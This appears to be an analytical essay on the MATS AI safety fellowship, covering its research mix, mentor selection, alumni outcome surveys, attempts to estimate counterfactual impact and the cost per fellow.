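The summer course, Alignment 201, had also gone poorly. About a quarter of scholars attended none of its four discussion groups, and its NPS was −18. Some mentors had told their scholars to prioritize other reading. MATS replaced the course with seven weekly discussions of AI strategy, on topics such as how hard alignment is and which government measures would reduce risk. Scholars took part unless they opted out.

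That did not work very well either. The median scholar attended four of the seven discussions, and more than half wanted fewer. Some found them too basic, and one complained that they took half a day, including the reading, just as deadlines approached. For the next program, MATS decided to hold more of the discussions early and let scholars opt in.

### Which research MATS supports

About a third of the summer projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, which test or show what AI models can do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. A commenter on the report by Rocket and colleagues worried that MATS was favoring work with quick, visible results over speculative and neglected ideas. When asked what shares would be better, the commenter tentatively suggested halving both, or cutting them even further.

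Kidd replied that MATS mainly aimed to make AI built with current methods safe, and that projects that often "touch reality" tended to have the highest expected value. MATS also supported speculative work, partly as a hedge. He said funders' preferences partly shaped the choice of mentors. He largely agreed with those preferences, but wanted a wider range of funders so that MATS could make more speculative bets.

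The winter program focused even more on interpretability. Kidd said in the comments on the report by utilistrutil and colleagues that 44% of scholars worked on it. Nanda had 10 of the 63 scholars, so the balance of research depends as much on how many places each mentor gets as on who the mentors are. The team agreed that mechanistic interpretability had taken up too much of the program, and planned to shift places toward oversight and control. Oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check, and control research tries to prevent harm even from AI systems that can't be trusted.

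| Share of scholars | Winter 2023–24 | Planned for Summer 2024 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% | 23% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 17% | 22% |

The last column groups scholars by their mentor's field, so its categories may not match the others exactly. Still, interpretability's share roughly halved in a year. The critic of the summer cohort got only part of what they had asked for, because evaluations did not shrink in the same way.

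MATS also changed who advises it on mentors. *MATS mentor selection*, a post written mainly by Daniel Filan and edited by Kidd, describes how 12 outside advisors rated the 87 people who applied to mentor in Winter 2024–25. MATS generally accepted anyone rated 7 or higher, and chose some of those rated between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. Half of the advisors worked on interpretability, yet MATS accepted only 7 of the 24 applicants in that field, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control.

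At first, MATS kept the advisors anonymous, hoping for more honest ratings. A commenter objected that statistics about the advisors' fields gave outsiders almost no way to check the process, and suggested letting advisors choose to be named. MATS later named 10 of the 12. Several, including Nanda and Perez, had been MATS mentors, though MATS did not count advisors' ratings of themselves.

The argument about governance (research on laws, policies and institutions for AI) was harder to settle. Akash, the AI policy worker who had questioned scholars' interest in lab jobs, wanted MATS to add many more governance mentors. He pointed to the ERA fellowship, where two thirds of fellows were going to work on governance or its technical side.

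Kidd answered that MATS had tried to find such mentors. It approached seven people for Summer 2023, but only one was interested. Another attempt that winter had little success. MATS then approached 25 people for the next two programs and heard from seven more who were interested. It had four governance mentors lined up for Summer 2024. Kidd thought that other fellowships had already recruited many of the available people, and that some might not want to be associated with MATS's social circle in Berkeley.

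That was a good explanation for 2023, but it became weaker as more mentors applied. For Winter 2024–25, 15 people applied to mentor in governance and strategy. MATS accepted six and gave them eight scholars, 10% of the cohort. By then, mentor applicants across all fields were asking for 223 scholars, and MATS planned to accept 80. Some of the governance applicants may not have been good enough, but MATS now had more of them than it chose to accept.

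## What alumni did next and how much MATS contributed

When a reader of the summer report asked about MATS's best research and most promising scholars, the team replied that it was too early to judge careers. MATS has since released four sets of figures on how many alumni work in the field.

| Date of the data | People covered | Share working on AI safety | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni of the first four programs | 78% | Survey |
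| December 2024 | 18 of the 36 extension scholars from Winter 2023–24 | 61% full time, 22% in part | Survey and interviews |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 106 alumni, mostly from recent cohorts | Conflicting figures | Opt-in survey |
| Late 2025 | Alumni from before 2025 | 80% | Not given with the figure |

### The 2024 alumni survey

The 78% in MATS's 2024 survey combines two groups. About 35 of the 72 respondents (49%) had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. The independent group could include both researchers with a grant and a clear agenda and people filling the time between job applications, and MATS didn't separate the two.

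Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum without peer review, though some alumni had conference and journal papers. About 39 respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer, which is at most 25 people.

The bigger uncertainty is about the alumni who didn't reply. The 46% response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 didn't respond. Among those who did, 56 worked in alignment. If none of the nonrespondents did, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. Neither extreme is likely. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to work in the field, the share was about 57%. People who have left AI safety have less reason to fill out a survey about it, so the survey's 78% is more likely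 to be too high than too low.

MATS also corrected its figure for alumni working on AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. The figure fell from 7% (five people) to 1.4% (one person in 72). Two of the original five had not completed the program before Winter 2023–24, so they were outside the survey's scope. Two others had replied in September 2024, after MATS assembled the data for its statistics.

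Counting both late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS rejected that figure because several other alumni had also replied late, and adding only the ones who worked on capabilities would inflate the share. That is correct, but 1.4% is not a good estimate for all alumni either, because MATS still didn't know what more than 80 others were doing. Two of the three were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The third was at a startup incubator and described the work as boosting safety.

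When a commenter asked what share of alumni had gone to frontier labs in any role, the team couldn't say. It replied that people on lab safety teams had generally chosen the alignment category, and that it was separately tracing where every alumnus worked, mostly from public information. That would largely solve the non-response problem.

### The extension scholars

MATS followed up with the Spring 2024 extension scholars about five months after the extension ended, and 18 of the 36 answered. Eleven were working full time on AI safety and four were doing some safety-related work. Of the 18, six were independent researchers, four were pursuing PhDs, and one had co-founded a safety organization, Decode Research. Three had no paid work, which MATS called a partial failure of its process for preparing people to leave.

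The same calculation as before puts the share of all 36 in full-time safety work between 31% and 81%.

Most of these scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to join one and did. One person joined a lab in a technical role outside safety, and at least one who had aimed for a lab was unemployed. Scholars had worried about this beforehand, citing lab job postings that asked for three to five years of engineering experience.

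The result looks poor compared with the mentors' prediction that 23 of 56 scholars in the same winter cohort could get an offer from a lab safety team within a year. But a scholar who got a lab job straight after the main program had little reason to apply for the extension, so the follow-up may have missed the most employable people. The group was also small and was observed only once.

MATS reports conflicting publication figures. Its summary gives 75% as the share of alumni who published in some form, "of which 57%" had a paper accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of the total. Later in the same report, MATS gives 57% as the share of the total cohort who published a peer-reviewed paper. The 75% could also include people who published only a blog post or some code.

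### Later figures

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again, received 123 replies and analyzed 106 of them. If the survey went to all 446 fellows MATS counted around the end of that year, about 28% answered. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treated the results as an upper bound on its impact.

A more basic problem is that MATS's employment figures conflict. Its written summary puts the share of respondents at AI safety organizations at 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort, but its table puts it at 83–100%. The table also places at least half of every group at a frontier lab, including all 18 respondents from the latest group. If the table were right, about 81% of respondents would have worked at frontier labs and about 95% at safety organizations. MATS probably miscoded employers, so these columns are best ignored.

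The summary also doesn't match the table on how MATS helped. According to the summary, alumni named connections and a stronger résumé more often than skills. In the table, alumni mentioned better research or technical skills most often (32 times), followed by a stronger résumé (30) and professional connections (24).

The publication figures look more believable. About 64% of respondents had published something since MATS, and the share was lowest in the two newest groups, who had the least time to publish.

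In a late 2025 appeal for donations, Kidd said that 80% of pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety and 10% had founded AI safety organizations or teams. In his list of statistics, he did not say how many alumni had been traced or define what counted as working on AI safety. MATS used similar percentages to advertise its summer 2026 program, but described the 10% as having "co-founded AI safety startups," a narrower category than organizations or teams. The advertisement also listed more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations.

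If the 80% came from the tracing exercise the team described in 2024, it is much better evidence than either survey, and it would mean that most alumni stay in the field. It would not show how many of them would have been there without MATS.

### What would have happened without MATS

Evaluators call this the counterfactual. MATS has mostly studied it by asking scholars to imagine it.

At the start of the winter program, utilistrutil and colleagues asked scholars what they would most likely be doing if MATS didn't exist. The most common answer, given by 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor. Another 13% said they would be doing alignment research with a mentor, so perhaps a third of the cohort expected to be doing alignment research anyway. Another 21% said they would be working at a tech company outside alignment. One scholar expected to be in the Astra Fellowship, a similar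 program in Berkeley, or failing that, working on a PhD.

Scholars gave Rocket and colleagues similarly mixed answers about what they would have done that summer without MATS. One would have worked with the same mentor remotely, but doubted they would have achieved much. Another would have been supporting research on AI capabilities. MATS probably made a large difference to what the second scholar did that summer, and a smaller difference to what the first did. The answers don't show where either scholar would have been two years later.

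In the alumni survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. (This is a different 78% from the share working in alignment.) MATS published only the combined figure, although the two words mean very different things. Suppose "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" means 70%. MATS would then be responsible for about 23% of the publications if everyone in the group chose "possibly," and about 55% if everyone chose "probably."

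The question is also too easy to say yes to, because someone who spends a summer at MATS writes about their work there, and that exact post or paper would rarely exist otherwise. A harder question would be whether they would have published something equally good without MATS.

Fewer alumni reported that MATS had sped up their publication, with 14% saying by one to six months and 10% by more than six. Only 8% said it had made the publication much better. These shares probably understate how much MATS helped, since alumni who think their paper would never have existed without MATS have no reason to say that MATS sped it up.

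The strongest claims came from founders. One respondent wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS," a statement Kidd later attributed to Apollo's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behavior. If a few people account for most of MATS's impact, this one example could matter more than all the percentages. A founder is well placed to know how the founders met and what they would have done instead. But the statement doesn't show whether somebody else would have started a similar organization, or what Apollo's staff would otherwise have done.

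Other founders were more cautious. The founder of Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside a model during training, said MATS's influence was "very hard to say," but thought that something like the research agenda would have appeared anyway and that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Kidd left out the opening caveat when he quoted this answer in 2026. One alumnus who had organized two conferences reported that they probably would not have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months. These can't all be true, so at least some respondents seem to have ticked boxes that didn't apply.

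MATS also asked whether it had made any of these outcomes worse. Many alumni said no. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, and another had strained relations with a PhD supervisor by leaving for a while. A third would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure this was an improvement. The most negative answer described a slightly bad experience overall that left the person feeling out of place in AI safety and less involved in it. MATS didn't report how many negative answers it got, and people who felt this way may have been less likely to reply.

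### Rejected applicants as a comparison group

The best outside critique of this evidence is *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* by Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist. She examined 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison group of any kind and only two had published a survey response rate. She considered MATS one of the most transparent.

She was most struck that 30% of MATS alumni would have come without a stipend. She argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be taking credit for qualities it selected for. Her worry is reasonable, but the stipend answer is weak evidence for it, because some alumni told MATS that they had savings or a job to return to, and anyone who valued the program highly would also be willing to attend for free.

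Thomas-Walters's proposed remedy is to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed a place. Programs' scores for applicants are imprecise, so the people just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally good. If 75% of those just above it work in AI safety 18 months later, and 60% of those just below it do, the program probably caused most of the 15-point difference. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It needs no new survey, because a researcher can look up most people's jobs and publications online. However, she notes that a program would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications this way.

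MATS's own data support the idea that its selection is imprecise. In an analysis of its admissions, MATS (2026) found that application information explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on the CodeSignal programming test predicted who got in, but in three cohorts they had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings of scholars during the program. Mentors rated only the people they had accepted, which weakens any such relationship, but luck clearly plays a part in who gets a place.

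Until recently, each mentor chose scholars separately, so MATS had no single cutoff to study. For summer 2026, MATS reviewed about 2,200 applications centrally. On the main technical track, language models graded applicants against a rubric, and roughly the top 600 could then apply to individual mentors. This created a score cutoff, but comparing applicants just above and below it would show almost nothing about the program's effect. Mentors almost never ranked anyone who had only just cleared the cutoff, so both groups had almost no chance of a place.

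The waitlist is more promising. MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 other applicants. It already tracks fellows' papers and citations, according to its *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, and could track those of waitlisted applicants too. But with groups this small, a study could reliably detect a difference in the share working in AI safety only if it were at least about 20 percentage points. Combining several cohorts would make smaller differences detectable.

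Another complication is that some rejected applicants in the comparison group would get into MATS later, and others would join a similar fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. The study would therefore measure the benefit of getting into MATS now over the next best option, which is less than the benefit of training in general. It would also test Kidd's claim that many strong rejected applicants lack good alternatives.

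A commenter objected, more fundamentally, that the method measures the effect on borderline applicants, while the best few may account for most of the impact. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make the most difference for borderline applicants. That seems plausible for getting a job but less convincing for starting an organization, where meeting the right co-founder can matter more than talent, as may have happened with Apollo.

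Even a perfect comparison of applicants would not show what employers would have done otherwise. If an alumnus takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled, the field gains nobody. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. The extension scholars' trouble finding jobs suggests that junior researchers were already competing for few openings in 2024. Thomas-Walters proposes asking hiring managers what they would have done if the person they hired had not applied.

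### Kidd's reply

Kidd replied in the comments that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that some of them may have been hired even without MATS. He reasoned that the best applicants would take a full-time job if they could get one, so those who chose MATS had no better option. This is evidence that MATS was better than their alternatives, but it doesn't show how much better.

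Thomas-Walters pointed out that researchers could also compare how long admitted and rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field. This would be fairer to MATS than a single check at 18 months, when a rejected applicant who had started work the week before would count the same as a fellow who had been working for a year.

Another commenter wanted MATS to go further and pick randomly among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that the world may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities, so weaker fellows in even one cohort could be a significant loss. Mentors are also volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he considers them MATS's main clients. MATS's most important results, such as new organizations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. He acknowledged that a trial might help MATS staff, including himself, find something more useful to do.

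These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to the study of past applicants because, as Thomas-Walters noted, it would not change who gets in. The commenter who wanted a lottery worried that MATS could run that study privately and publish the result only if it was flattering. Announcing the outcome measures and analysis in advance would reduce that risk.

Kidd said that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than an internal one, but that it would need people with expertise in AI safety strategy, who are scarce. He said he would fund an independent evaluator for the field if MATS did not have a conflict of interest. He also said that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of MATS, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results.

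In Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of that funder's staff describes the funder's view in general terms, citing surveys and conversations that suggest past efforts to bring people into the field had large effects. The funder knows far more about MATS than an outside reader does, but it is also judging its own grants.

### What a fellow costs

MATS offered each summer 2026 fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, for a total of $27,000. For autumn 2026, it offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month of computing, or about $30,000 over ten weeks. The summer 2027 offer totals $43,200. The full cost is higher because MATS also pays for housing, meals, travel, offices and staff, though some fellows may not use their whole computing budget.

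The cost of each researcher MATS adds to the field depends heavily on a missing figure, the share of fellows who would have entered AI safety without the program. If 80% of fellows end up in AI safety and only the $27,000 per fellow is counted, each additional researcher costs $45,000 if 20% would have entered the field anyway, and $135,000 if 60% would have.
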